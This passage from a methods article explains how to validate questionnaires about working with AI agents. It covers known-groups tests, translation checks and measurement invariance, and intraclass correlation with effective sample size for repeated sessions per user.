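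The last test compares *known groups*, which should get different scores if the questionnaire works. As expected, on Chen and colleagues' scale, people who called their AI a confidant scored between those who saw it as a tool and those who saw it as a friend or partner. But participants chose their own group in the same survey, so the result mainly shows that their answers were consistent. For a session questionnaire, researchers could create the groups by randomly giving half of the users an agent that loses its instructions after an hour, then test whether those users report more strain and reach fewer of their goals.

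### The same meaning in other languages and groups

If the bus company's German office uses a translation, a difference in scores may come from the wording. Ma and colleagues took the usual precautions when translating the BUS-11 chatbot scale into Chinese. Two people translated it independently and agreed on a draft, a third translated the draft back into English, and an English speaker compared the result with the original.

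Problems can remain after such a procedure. Some participants were unsure what the item on privacy risks referred to. The published paper also gives two conflicting English versions of one item. One is "The chatbot only gives me the information I need", and the other says that the chatbot does not provide relevant information. The Chinese wording matches the first, so the second is probably an error in the paper. But if participants were shown a reversed statement like that, their answers would have the opposite meaning.

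Cognitive interviews in each language can catch such errors. *Development of the Canadian Eating Practices Screener for Adolescents* describes a plan to interview 8 to 10 people per round in English and as many in French. The researchers retested unsatisfactory items in the next round.

The statistical check is called *measurement invariance*. It treats a person's answer *x* to an item as

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

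where *η* is the hidden quantity, such as strain, *λ* is how strongly the item responds to it, *τ* is the item's starting level and *ε* is random error. Researchers first test whether the same items belong together in both groups, then whether *λ* is equal, and then whether *τ* is. Suppose English and German users are equally strained, but the German word for "frustrated" is milder and people agree to it more readily. Its *τ* is then higher, and the German office would appear more frustrated with the same agent.

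The same check applies to groups of users who speak the same language. A programmer may take "checking the agent's work" to mean running tests, while an analyst who doesn't program may think of reading the summary. Comparisons between countries or social groups, like those in the seven-country survey *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), are meaningful only if the items work the same way in every group. Neither Müller and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues have tested their scales this way.

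### How much ten sessions from one person are worth

Suppose the company collects ten sessions from each of 40 employees. It has 400 questionnaires, but they are not 400 independent pieces of evidence, because a strict rater will be strict all ten times. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike one person's scores are. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between people:

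$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance within people}}$$

A value of 0 means two sessions by the same person are no more alike than sessions by two different people. A value of 1 means each person gives the same score every time, so the nine later sessions add no information.

Sikkel, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, describe the same problem in heart research, where scientists measure many cells from each animal. They give a formula for the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. For *n* people with *m* sessions each, and an ICC of 0.4, it gives

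$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n \times m}{1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}} = \frac{40 \times 10}{1 + 9 \times 0.4} = \frac{400}{4.6} \approx 87$$

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the average is about 0.21 points, but researchers who treated the sessions as independent would report 0.10. Such mistakes can produce false discoveries. When Sikkel and colleagues treated 155 cells from 20 rats as independent, cells from rats with heart failure seemed to respond significantly more slowly (*p* = 0.018). After they accounted for the clustering, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.109).

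More sessions from the same people help very little:

| Users | Sessions each | Total sessions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 77 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 87 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 93 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 182 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to people's judgements of AI output, points out that one person's sessions can never be worth more than 1/ICC independent sessions, however many that person contributes. With an ICC of 0.4, the limit is 2.5 independent sessions per person, or 100 for all 40 employees.

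The figure of 0.4 is assumed but plausible. In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, 312 students kept a diary for 14 days, and the ICC was 0.47 for both their daily use of AI and their confidence in their own learning. The ICC was higher in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), where 90 people rated messages from a language model that encouraged them to exercise, and differences between people accounted for 54% to 81% of the variation. They rated several messages in a row for each situation, which probably made their ratings more alike than ratings of separate afternoons would be. With an ICC of 0.7, the company's 400 sessions would give only as much information as 55 independent ones.

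Repeated sessions are much more useful for comparing two models. If 20 employees use one model and 20 use the other, for ten sessions each, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.42 points. If all 40 use each model for five sessions, in random order, the number of questionnaires is the same, but the margin is about 0.15 points because differences in how strictly employees rate cancel out. This assumes that the difference between the models is about the same for everyone. If one model suits some employees and the other suits the rest, the margin will be wider, and the company will again need more people.
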